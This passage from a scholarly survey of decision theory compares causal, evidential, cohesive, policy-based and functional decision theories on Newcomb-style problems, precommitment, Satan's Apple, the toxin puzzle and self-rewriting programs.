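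The case also shows a difference between choosing a plan and carrying it out. Every plan that includes a swap is $60 worse than picking the final box at once, so the agent should not plan to swap. She cannot settle on keeping any particular box either, because the next one would then look better. Schwarz allows that she might end up following one of the three plans to keep a box simply because her indecision has to end somehow. But once she has picked the box, CDT tells her to swap it. DC3 technically holds, because none of the plans was choosable, but a version that covered plans she might acceptably end up following would fail.

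Schwarz thinks that if she could settle only whether to swap, and not which box to pick, she should decide to swap even before picking. The predictor has already foreseen whether she will swap, and swapping pays more either way. As in Newcomb's problem, whether she would want to bind herself depends on the timing. Binding herself to keep her first box would save her $60 on average if she did it before the prediction, but would cost her $10 if she did it after picking.

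### Sequential versions of both theories

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines formal rules for agents that repeatedly act and observe the results. The value of an act is the utility of the next observation plus the value of continuing from there, calculated backward from the end of a fixed lifetime. The rules allow only policies in which each act is best at the time the agent takes it, so they build in a form of dynamic consistency.

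Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) found two natural ways to extend EDT to sequential decisions: the agent can condition on her next act alone or on her whole future policy. CDT has only one extension, because they proved that intervening on the whole policy gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next act. The probabilities are the same because future interventions provide no evidence about the hidden facts the agent is trying to guess.

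The version of EDT that conditions on a whole policy can also rate a plan highly without allowing the agent to carry it out. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. With a 99% accurate predictor, looking and then taking one box whatever she sees is worth $990,000, the same as taking one box without looking. But once she has seen what is in the box, taking both is worth $1,000 more, so she would abandon the plan. She therefore avoids looking. Gallow describes a follower of EDT who would give up $60 to avoid seeing the contents in a smaller version of the problem.

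Whether EDT is dynamically consistent can also depend on how we interpret plans. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, use a definition close to DC3. They report that EDT violates it if a plan of the form "if E happens, do a" counts as true whenever E doesn't happen. They argue that EDT does better if we read the plan as an ordinary indicative conditional about what the agent does if E in fact happens. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions behind the charges of inconsistency against EDT and CDT, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar charge. If that is right, CDT's dynamic inconsistency is not by itself a reason to prefer EDT.

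### When binding and planning come apart

Everitt and colleagues also give an example in which an agent pays to bind herself and carries out her plan without difficulty. Before the prediction, she can pay $300,000 to sign a contract like the one described earlier, with a $2,000 penalty for taking both boxes. In their model, signing guarantees that the predictor will expect one-boxing.

| Plan | Value under sequential CDT | Value under either sequential EDT |
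|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, take both boxes | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Don't sign, take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Don't sign, take both boxes | $501,000 | $11,000 |

Under CDT, the best plan is to sign and then take one box. With the penalty in place, she follows this plan, so she can want to bind herself without failing to carry out the best plan.

The $501,000 for refusing the contract and taking both boxes assumes an even chance that the million is there. Everitt and colleagues do not let the causal agent use her later two-boxing as evidence about whether it is. If she forecast that choice and conditioned on the forecast, refusing would be worth only $11,000. She signs either way when the contract costs $300,000. If it cost $600,000, signing would be worth $400,000. An agent who conditioned on her forecast would still sign, but the agent in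 their model would refuse, take both boxes and probably get $1,000.

The coin variant of Newcomb Insurance has the opposite combination. Under best-equilibrium CDT, the agent cannot carry out the only plan she could choose, but she does not want to bind herself. When she chooses one step at a time, she takes one box and bets on the predictor, and gets $125. If she could fix both choices at once, she could not choose this plan, because with $100 in the box she would do better to take both boxes and bet against the predictor. She would instead toss the coin, for an expected $75. Before the prediction, she would therefore pay up to $50 to avoid being able to fix both choices at once. She passes the willingness-to-bind test but violates DC1.

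Whatever the box contains, the coin plan does at least as well as what she actually does, which is to take one box and bet on the predictor. If the box is full, each is worth $125 on average. If it is empty, the coin plan is worth $25, while her actual choices lose $75. But the box is certain to be full if she decides to take one box and has only an even chance of being full if she uses the coin. Schwarz shows that, apart from the cases he calls bizarre, best-equilibrium CDT violates DC1 only where having control over all the choices at once is evidence that the agent has been given worse options.

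Schwarz advises her not to use a power to bind her later choice, but this advice is hard to follow if she already has the power when she chooses the boxes. If she were sure she would take one box and leave the power unused, she would also be sure the box contained $100. She could then get $175 by taking both boxes and binding herself to bet against the predictor, so leaving the power unused would not be an equilibrium. To get the $125, she has to turn down the power before the predictor examines her.

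## Whether the wish to bind oneself counts against causal decision theory

A critic of CDT can leave bets and sequences of choices aside and argue directly from the one-boxing drug. This argument from precommitment has two premises and a conclusion:

- Before the prediction, a causal decision theorist would pay to make herself take one box.
- A good theory of choice does not recommend acts that its own followers would pay to prevent.
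- Therefore, CDT is not a good theory of choice.

Nearly all decision theorists accept the premise about what she would pay, so the dispute is over the premise about good theories. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had precommitted. Precommitment takes foresight and can be expensive, and a person who didn't need the drug would save its cost. They also expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, have told them or written that this inconsistency over time is rational.

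The premise about good theories needs exceptions, as Meacham shows. If a woman knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before she can bet on it, she would do better to commit now to betting on heads than to follow a sensible theory later. Someone who cares about other people's happiness but expects to care only about money in the future would also want to prevent some of her later choices, even if they were rational given her new values. Meacham therefore applies the test only to people who will keep their values, update their beliefs properly and almost certainly follow the theory. The agent in Newcomb's problem meets all these conditions, so the exceptions don't help CDT.

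A causal decision theorist has a better reply, which is that "pay to prevent" is ambiguous. She would pay up to $979,000 for the drug, but she would also pay up to $1,000 to avoid a secret device that made her take one box. The premise is plausible if it covers only acts that a person would want to change with everything else held fixed, but two-boxing isn't such an act. If it also covers acts that a person would give up in return for a more favourable prediction, it applies to two-boxing but is harder to accept. It would then condemn Column for exploiting Row's trust in McClennen's game, because Column would have liked to bind himself beforehand.

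This reply doesn't apply to Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer, who would pay even for a secret device that stopped her from buying a box. Defending CDT in that case requires a more general reason to discount the wish to bind oneself.

### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) offer such a reason in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. She can take and eat any finite number of pieces without penalty, but God will expel her from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many.

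In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is worth 1/4, and so on, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from the Garden, which is worth −10 to her. She believes that taking one piece has no influence on whether she takes any other. Each piece is therefore worth taking, whether she takes finitely many others and stays in the Garden or takes infinitely many and is expelled anyway. She takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have refused them all and had 0.

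Making a plan doesn't help, because if Eve decides to stop after a million pieces, she will then have the same reason to take the next piece as she had to take the others. If she could bind herself, she could take the first million and then stop. No stopping point is best, since taking one more piece is always slightly better, but many are very good. The binding would have to be extremely reliable, because if she still had a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the rest, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many.

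Arntzenius and colleagues compare Eve to an infinite group of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should advise her to take piece 37. Each adviser reasons correctly, but their combined advice gets her expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational people may be "punished, not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They deny that a series of rational choices can be irrational as a whole, because people only face particular decisions at particular times.

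This defence has a drawback. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* shows that agents in such cases are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that drains their money, even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle. If a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who lack a binding act, such as taking the drug, the result doesn't count against the theory.

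Applied to Newcomb's problem, the principle would let a defender of CDT blame the two-boxer's poverty on the lack of a drug. But Eve would gain even from a binding that nobody could detect, because the harm comes from what she takes, while the two-boxer would gain only if the binding changed the prediction. The principle also does not help CDT when the prediction comes too early for any binding to affect it.

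### Who the predictor rewards

Defenders of CDT more often rely on Gibbard and Harper's reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent. Any theory that forbids one-boxing would count the rich one-boxers as irrational.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer, as Yudkowsky had before, that the predictor responds only to the act it expects, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Greene (2018) similarly says in *Success-First Decision Theories* that a predictor who rewarded predicted irrationality would create a different problem. He thinks causal decision theorists should admit that rational agents do worse in Newcomb's problem. He takes the same view of Satan's Apple, where each of Eve's choices has the best available effects but the choices together lead to disaster.

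A causal decision theorist can admit this and still object to comparing one-boxers with two-boxers, because the two groups are offered different amounts of money. The more damaging reply to evidentialists is that EDT has the same problem.

### When both boxes are transparent

Gibbard and Harper's case with two transparent boxes shows this. The predictor puts the million in the large box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 after seeing the contents of both boxes. But followers of EDT, like followers of CDT, take both boxes once they see them.

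A 99% accurate predictor foresees this, so an agent who follows either theory has only a 1% chance of finding the million. If she could bind herself beforehand to leave the $1,000 whenever both boxes were full, and to take it otherwise, she would do far better:

E[U | do(bind)] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

E[U | do(stay free)] = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

A follower of either theory would therefore pay up to $979,010 to prevent the act their theory recommends. The argument from precommitment counts against EDT for the same reason it counts against CDT, so it can't be a reason to prefer EDT.

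Many people find it strange to leave $1,000 behind in plain view. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a case from Parfit in which most people have the opposite intuition. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He can't enforce payment, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she is safe, paying brings her no benefit, so followers of CDT and EDT would refuse. The driver foresees this and probably leaves them behind.

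| What the predictor or driver expects, and what she does | Transparent boxes | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Expects her to give up $1,000, and she does | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| Expects her to give up $1,000, and she keeps it | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Expects her to keep it | $1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Every payoff in the desert case is $1,001,000 lower than the corresponding payoff in the boxes case, so the choices have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that our intuitions depend on how the problem is described, and they recommend giving up the $1,000 in both cases. But they acknowledge that refusing to pay would betray someone who had saved the agent's life. People who want to keep a promise have a reason to pay that the dollar amounts don't include, and the boxes case involves no promise.

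Meacham describes another case, due to Arntzenius, in which EDT does worse than CDT. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. Before every game, an agent must bet on one of the teams.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees pays $1 if it wins and costs $2 if it loses, so it is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game. A bet on the Red Sox pays $2 or costs $1, so it is worth −$0.70. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win it. Under EDT, she backs the Red Sox whatever the predictor announces, because that bet pays more if she is going to win and costs less if she is going to lose. Over ten games, she can expect to lose $7. A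 causal decision theorist ignores the announcements, because her bets don't affect who wins the game. She backs the Yankees and can expect to win $7.

These cases let causal decision theorists answer "why ain'cha rich?" by pointing out that evidentialists are sometimes poorer too. They lose this answer if they accept the Binding Principle, because a follower of EDT who could bind herself would do so before looking at the boxes or hearing about her bets, and would then do as well as anyone. Under the principle, EDT is excused in both cases, but CDT still does badly when the prediction comes too early to influence. Adopting the principle to excuse CDT in Satan's Apple therefore strengthens the case for EDT.

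### Meacham's comparison with random choice

Meacham doesn't think either theory should get this excuse. He compares the Binding Principle with a similar defence of CDT in Death in Damascus, according to which the traveller's instability doesn't count against CDT because it arises only for people who lack an unpredictable coin.

Meacham rejects this because giving the traveller a coin changes his problem. The coin raises his chance of surviving from almost none to even. Having such a coin would be good, but so would knowing everything, and nobody thinks we may ignore a theory's bad results for people who aren't omniscient. In the same way, if a theory leads Eve to disaster, we can't defend it by saying that she would have been safe with an option she didn't have.

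The instability can leave an agent worse off. In a variant by Reed Richter, the traveller is an hour's walk from either city, with five hours left until jackals come out to eat anyone still in the desert. He is tired and wants to arrive soon. Because each city looks worse as he walks towards it, he can foresee that he will spend four hours walking back and forth. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and go straight there.

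Meacham accepts the weaker principle that a bad result shouldn't count against any particular theory if no theory could avoid it without having agents bind themselves. This doesn't help CDT or EDT, because he can describe a theory that avoids these results without binding.

Schwarz doesn't share that premise about coins. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, he holds that ideally rational agents need the ability to randomise, and he has some sympathy for the view that they also need the ability to bind themselves. If so, people who lack these abilities fall short of the ideal, and we shouldn't be surprised that a theory designed for ideal agents serves them badly. But placing the fault in the agent rather than the theory still leaves Eve without advice about what to do with the abilities she has.

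### Judging theories by their success

Greene proposes to use thought experiments to test decision theories as a pharmacologist tests medicines, by changing one thing and recording the effect. He argues that the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which thing to change. If we change only the act, two-boxers receive $1,000 more than they would have by one-boxing, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. If we change the theory that people follow, early enough to affect the prediction, those whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get the $1 million.

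A fair test of a decision theory needs subjects with accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to reason, so that the results reflect the theory and not their mistakes. The subjects also must not be rewarded or punished merely for following a particular theory. A demon who killed every follower of CDT would show no more about the theory than a poisoner who killed every patient on a drug would show about the drug.

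Greene's approach also distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. Changing a person's decision theory can't remove the lesion, so followers of a theory that forbids smoking lose some pleasure and gain nothing. A success-based theory can therefore recommend both one-boxing and smoking.

Sjölander turns a similar idea into a formula by imagining a policy-maker who can decide which theory a whole population follows. With the payoffs used here, the average result is:

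$1,000 × P(two-boxing) + $1,000,000 × P(the predictor expects one-boxing)

Let Δ be the amount by which teaching people CDT instead of EDT raises the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing. If all EDT followers take one box and all CDT followers take both, EDT's average advantage is $1,000,000Δ − $1,000. CDT does better if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor is 99% accurate and responds fully to the change of theory, Δ is 0.98 and EDT's average advantage is $979,000.

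This is exactly what the causal decision theorist would pay for the drug. Comparing theories by their success in Newcomb's problem therefore repeats the argument from precommitment for a population, without independently supporting it. A two-boxer can accept Sjölander's figures as a reason to teach people EDT and still deny that they show which act is rational.

Greene tests theories instead of acts because he believes rationality shouldn't be a handicap. If two people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, he thinks the more rational one should tend to do better. The idea is attractive, but a two-boxer will question whether the one-boxer had the same luck, since the one-boxer found a million dollars in her box and the two-boxer didn't. Greene can reply that the difference came from how they decide. But his own approach rules out that reply if the prediction was made before the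 agent was born. A test would then measure the effects of whatever produced the agent, and the agent couldn't gain the million by adopting a different theory.

### Evaluating a strategy from the beginning

Some theorists try to give the agent the benefits of binding without the drug. McClennen's resolute chooser partly achieves this, but Greene points out that she must resolve before the prediction is made. In the usual story, the agent learns about the game only when she is standing in front of the boxes, so she has made no resolution and takes both.

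Meacham's cohesive decision theory asks instead what she would have bound herself to do, whether or not she ever had the chance. A comprehensive strategy assigns an available act to every decision problem she might face. She evaluates each strategy (CS) using her initial credences (ic), the probabilities she started with, and her initial utilities (iu):

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

The sum runs over all possible worlds w. The colon stands for either conditioning on the strategy or intervening on it, so the theory has an evidential and a causal version. In both, she performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present problem. Her evidence still matters, because a strategy can assign different acts to people with different evidence. But she uses her initial probabilities to decide which strategy is best.

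Under this theory, Eve may stop after finitely many pieces of apple without needing willpower or an earlier plan. The obvious objection is that people should do what seems best on their current evidence, not on the evidence they had at the beginning. Meacham answers that this begs the question if "best" means having the highest expected utility in the standard sense. He thinks we should judge the theory by whether its recommendations are intuitively right, and he concedes that some aren't. For example, the evidential version requires the agent to leave $1,000 behind in plain view. The theory also implies that a drinker who would probably give in to temptation should go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober.

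Greene also objects that the causal version, the only one that gives the right answer about the smoking lesion, may not reliably recommend one-boxing. If we strip away all the agent's evidence, she doesn't know whether the predictor has already acted. Let t be her initial probability that it hasn't. With a 99% accurate predictor, a one-boxing strategy is worth 980,000t − 1,000 more than a two-boxing one, so she should one-box only if t is above about 0.1%. Greene doubts that a person without any evidence could have a definite probability that it is now before noon on a particular day. Even if she could, moving the prediction to an earlier date might change what she should do, although one-boxers would do as well as before.

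### Spohn's earlier decision

Spohn keeps CDT but changes the causal graph so that the agent counts the effects of the state that produces her choice. He represents that state by a single variable that causes both her act and the prediction, and she intervenes on this variable instead of on the act.

Spohn thinks the idea is clearest in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers a man $10,000 if, by midnight, he intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make him feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check his intention, and he'll receive the money whether or not he drinks. By noon he will have no reason to drink, and since he knows this, he seems unable to form the intention. Spohn replies that truly deciding includes refusing to reconsider. If the man decides this way before midnight, the effects include the money and the sickness,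 and the money is worth much more to him. He therefore decides to drink, and at noon he does so without further thought.

Spohn doesn't generally treat acts as evidence about their causes. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he would smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person would neither want to smoke nor do so.

Spohn's account depends on whether the agent decides early enough. The toxin puzzle explicitly requires an early decision, but an agent who first hears about Newcomb's problem when she is already facing the boxes seems to decide after the prediction. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, just as a person who has never thought about whether polar bears live in Africa already believes that they don't. He admits that this may be the weak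 part of his account.

Ellery Eells drew a different graph, in which some earlier factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision. The tickle defence then implies that the agent should take both boxes. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* reaches one-boxing differently, by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

Schwarz interprets Spohn as recommending that everyone bind themselves in advance, in case they ever meet such a predictor. A person who had done this would take one box at t2, but she would be carrying out a plan like a machine and wouldn't be deciding anything. On this reading, Spohn shows how a rational person might come to one-box, but not that choosing to one-box at t2 could be rational.

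### Policies and decision functions

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett develops policy-based causal decision theory, partly with artificial agents in mind. Other people may be able to read an AI's source code, and the AI may have copies that decide as it does. Barnett agrees with CDT that an agent should consider only what depends causally on her choice, but takes that choice to be a policy for how to act. Her policy can causally affect predictors and simulations, which respond to how she would behave, even though her act cannot.

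Most surprisingly, the theory's agent doesn't condition on observations she makes at certain times. If she based her choice on seeing the million in the transparent case, she would take both boxes, and a good predictor would foresee it. Barnett therefore considers ignoring such observations essential, and also a virtue for an agent who, like the hitchhiker, needs to give reliable assurances. A critic can agree that it makes her more trustworthy and still find it odd that she should ignore a fact she can see. The theory also has to specify when an agent's policy comes into existence, because a policy can causally affect only later predictions.

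Functional decision theory (FDT) avoids this question about time by giving up the requirement of a causal connection. Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes in her beliefs and observations and gives an act as its output. If P stands for her beliefs, G for her model of what depends on what, and x for her observations, she chooses the act a that maximises:

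E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

She intervenes on the function's output, and everything that depends on that output changes with it. Two calculators will both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. Likewise, a good model of her gives the same output as she does. One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 to her and two-boxing $11,000, even if the predictor built its model before she was born. In the smoking lesion problem, she smokes because the lesion doesn't model her decision.

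A function has only one output for a given input, so when the agent supposes that her decision function has a different output, she supposes something mathematically impossible, like 6288 + 1048 being 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They also don't know how to work out from evidence which things depend on a function's output. They are somewhat reassured that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is false, whereas an agent who has worked out what she will do has to reason about an output she knows is impossible.

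### Newcomb's Revenge

All these theories try to make the agent the kind of person who does well when others predict her. Schwarz questions whether one-boxers are that kind of person in general. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, an agent again chooses between taking only an opaque box and also taking a transparent box that contains $1,000. A demon has tried to find out what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it concluded that she would take both boxes there, and nothing if it concluded that she would take only the opaque one.

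Nothing the agent does in this game affects the demon's judgment about what they would do in the original problem, so everyone takes both boxes, including followers of FDT. If the demon is 99% accurate, people who would two-box in the original problem receive $991,000 on average, and people who would one-box receive $11,000.

Suppose someone has to decide whether to bind herself to one-boxing in the original problem before she knows which of the two games she will play. Binding gains her $979,000 if she plays the original and loses her $980,000 if she plays Newcomb's Revenge. She should bind herself only if she thinks the original is at least slightly more likely. Schwarz regards the two games as equally far-fetched, and therefore sees no general reason to want to be a one-boxer.

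A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that situations like Newcomb's problem are common, since people often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that this may be true if people care only about money or prison sentences, but real people also care about integrity, their reputation and the person they are dealing with. An ordinary decision theory that takes these values into account may already recommend being trustworthy.

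Supporters of FDT might also call Newcomb's Revenge unfair. Schwarz thinks it is no more unfair than the original, because each predictor favours people with a certain disposition. But in the original problem, an agent can get the million by predictably performing a particular act in that problem, whereas in Newcomb's Revenge, people who perform the same act receive very different amounts because of what they would do in another problem. This difference is a reason to give the case less weight when comparing how well theories handle a particular choice. It doesn't support the broader claim that followers of FDT do better overall, which depends on the problems they are likely to meet.

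### Programs that rewrite themselves

A computer program may be able to bind itself by changing its own code. Suppose a program follows CDT and rewrites itself at 7:00, expecting to meet several predictors later.

Like the program that writes Arbital's "Son of CDT", the agent writes new code that takes one box unless the predictor relies only on a copy of the old code made at 6:59. It makes this exception because nothing it does at 7:00 can affect that predictor's prediction.

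Whether the program can influence the prediction depends on whether the predictor's information comes from before or after the rewriting, not on when the prediction is made. The program can't influence a predictor that decides at noon using only the copy from 6:59.

The same exception can stop identical programs from cooperating. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason alike, in which each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Suppose two identical programs on separate computers follow CDT, and both rewrite themselves at 7:00 before playing this game. Neither affects what the other writes, so each writes a rule to defect against the other, and they get $1,000 each. But if someone makes two copies of one successor after 7:00, those copies will cooperate,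 because the rule written at 7:00 determines what both do.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the rewriting as evidence against CDT. They grant that a theory may deserve credit for detecting its own flaws, but they doubt that the correct theory of rational choice would advise its followers to replace it at the first opportunity. They think the exceptions make the result worse, because FDT's advice depends on how accurately a predictor models the agent and not on a special date.

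A defender of CDT can draw the opposite lesson from the exceptions. If the program had concluded that one-boxing was the right response to accurate predictors, it would have written a one-boxing rule for all of them. It writes that rule only where doing so changes what a predictor will put in the box. With the others it still takes both boxes, as it would have done before 7:00.
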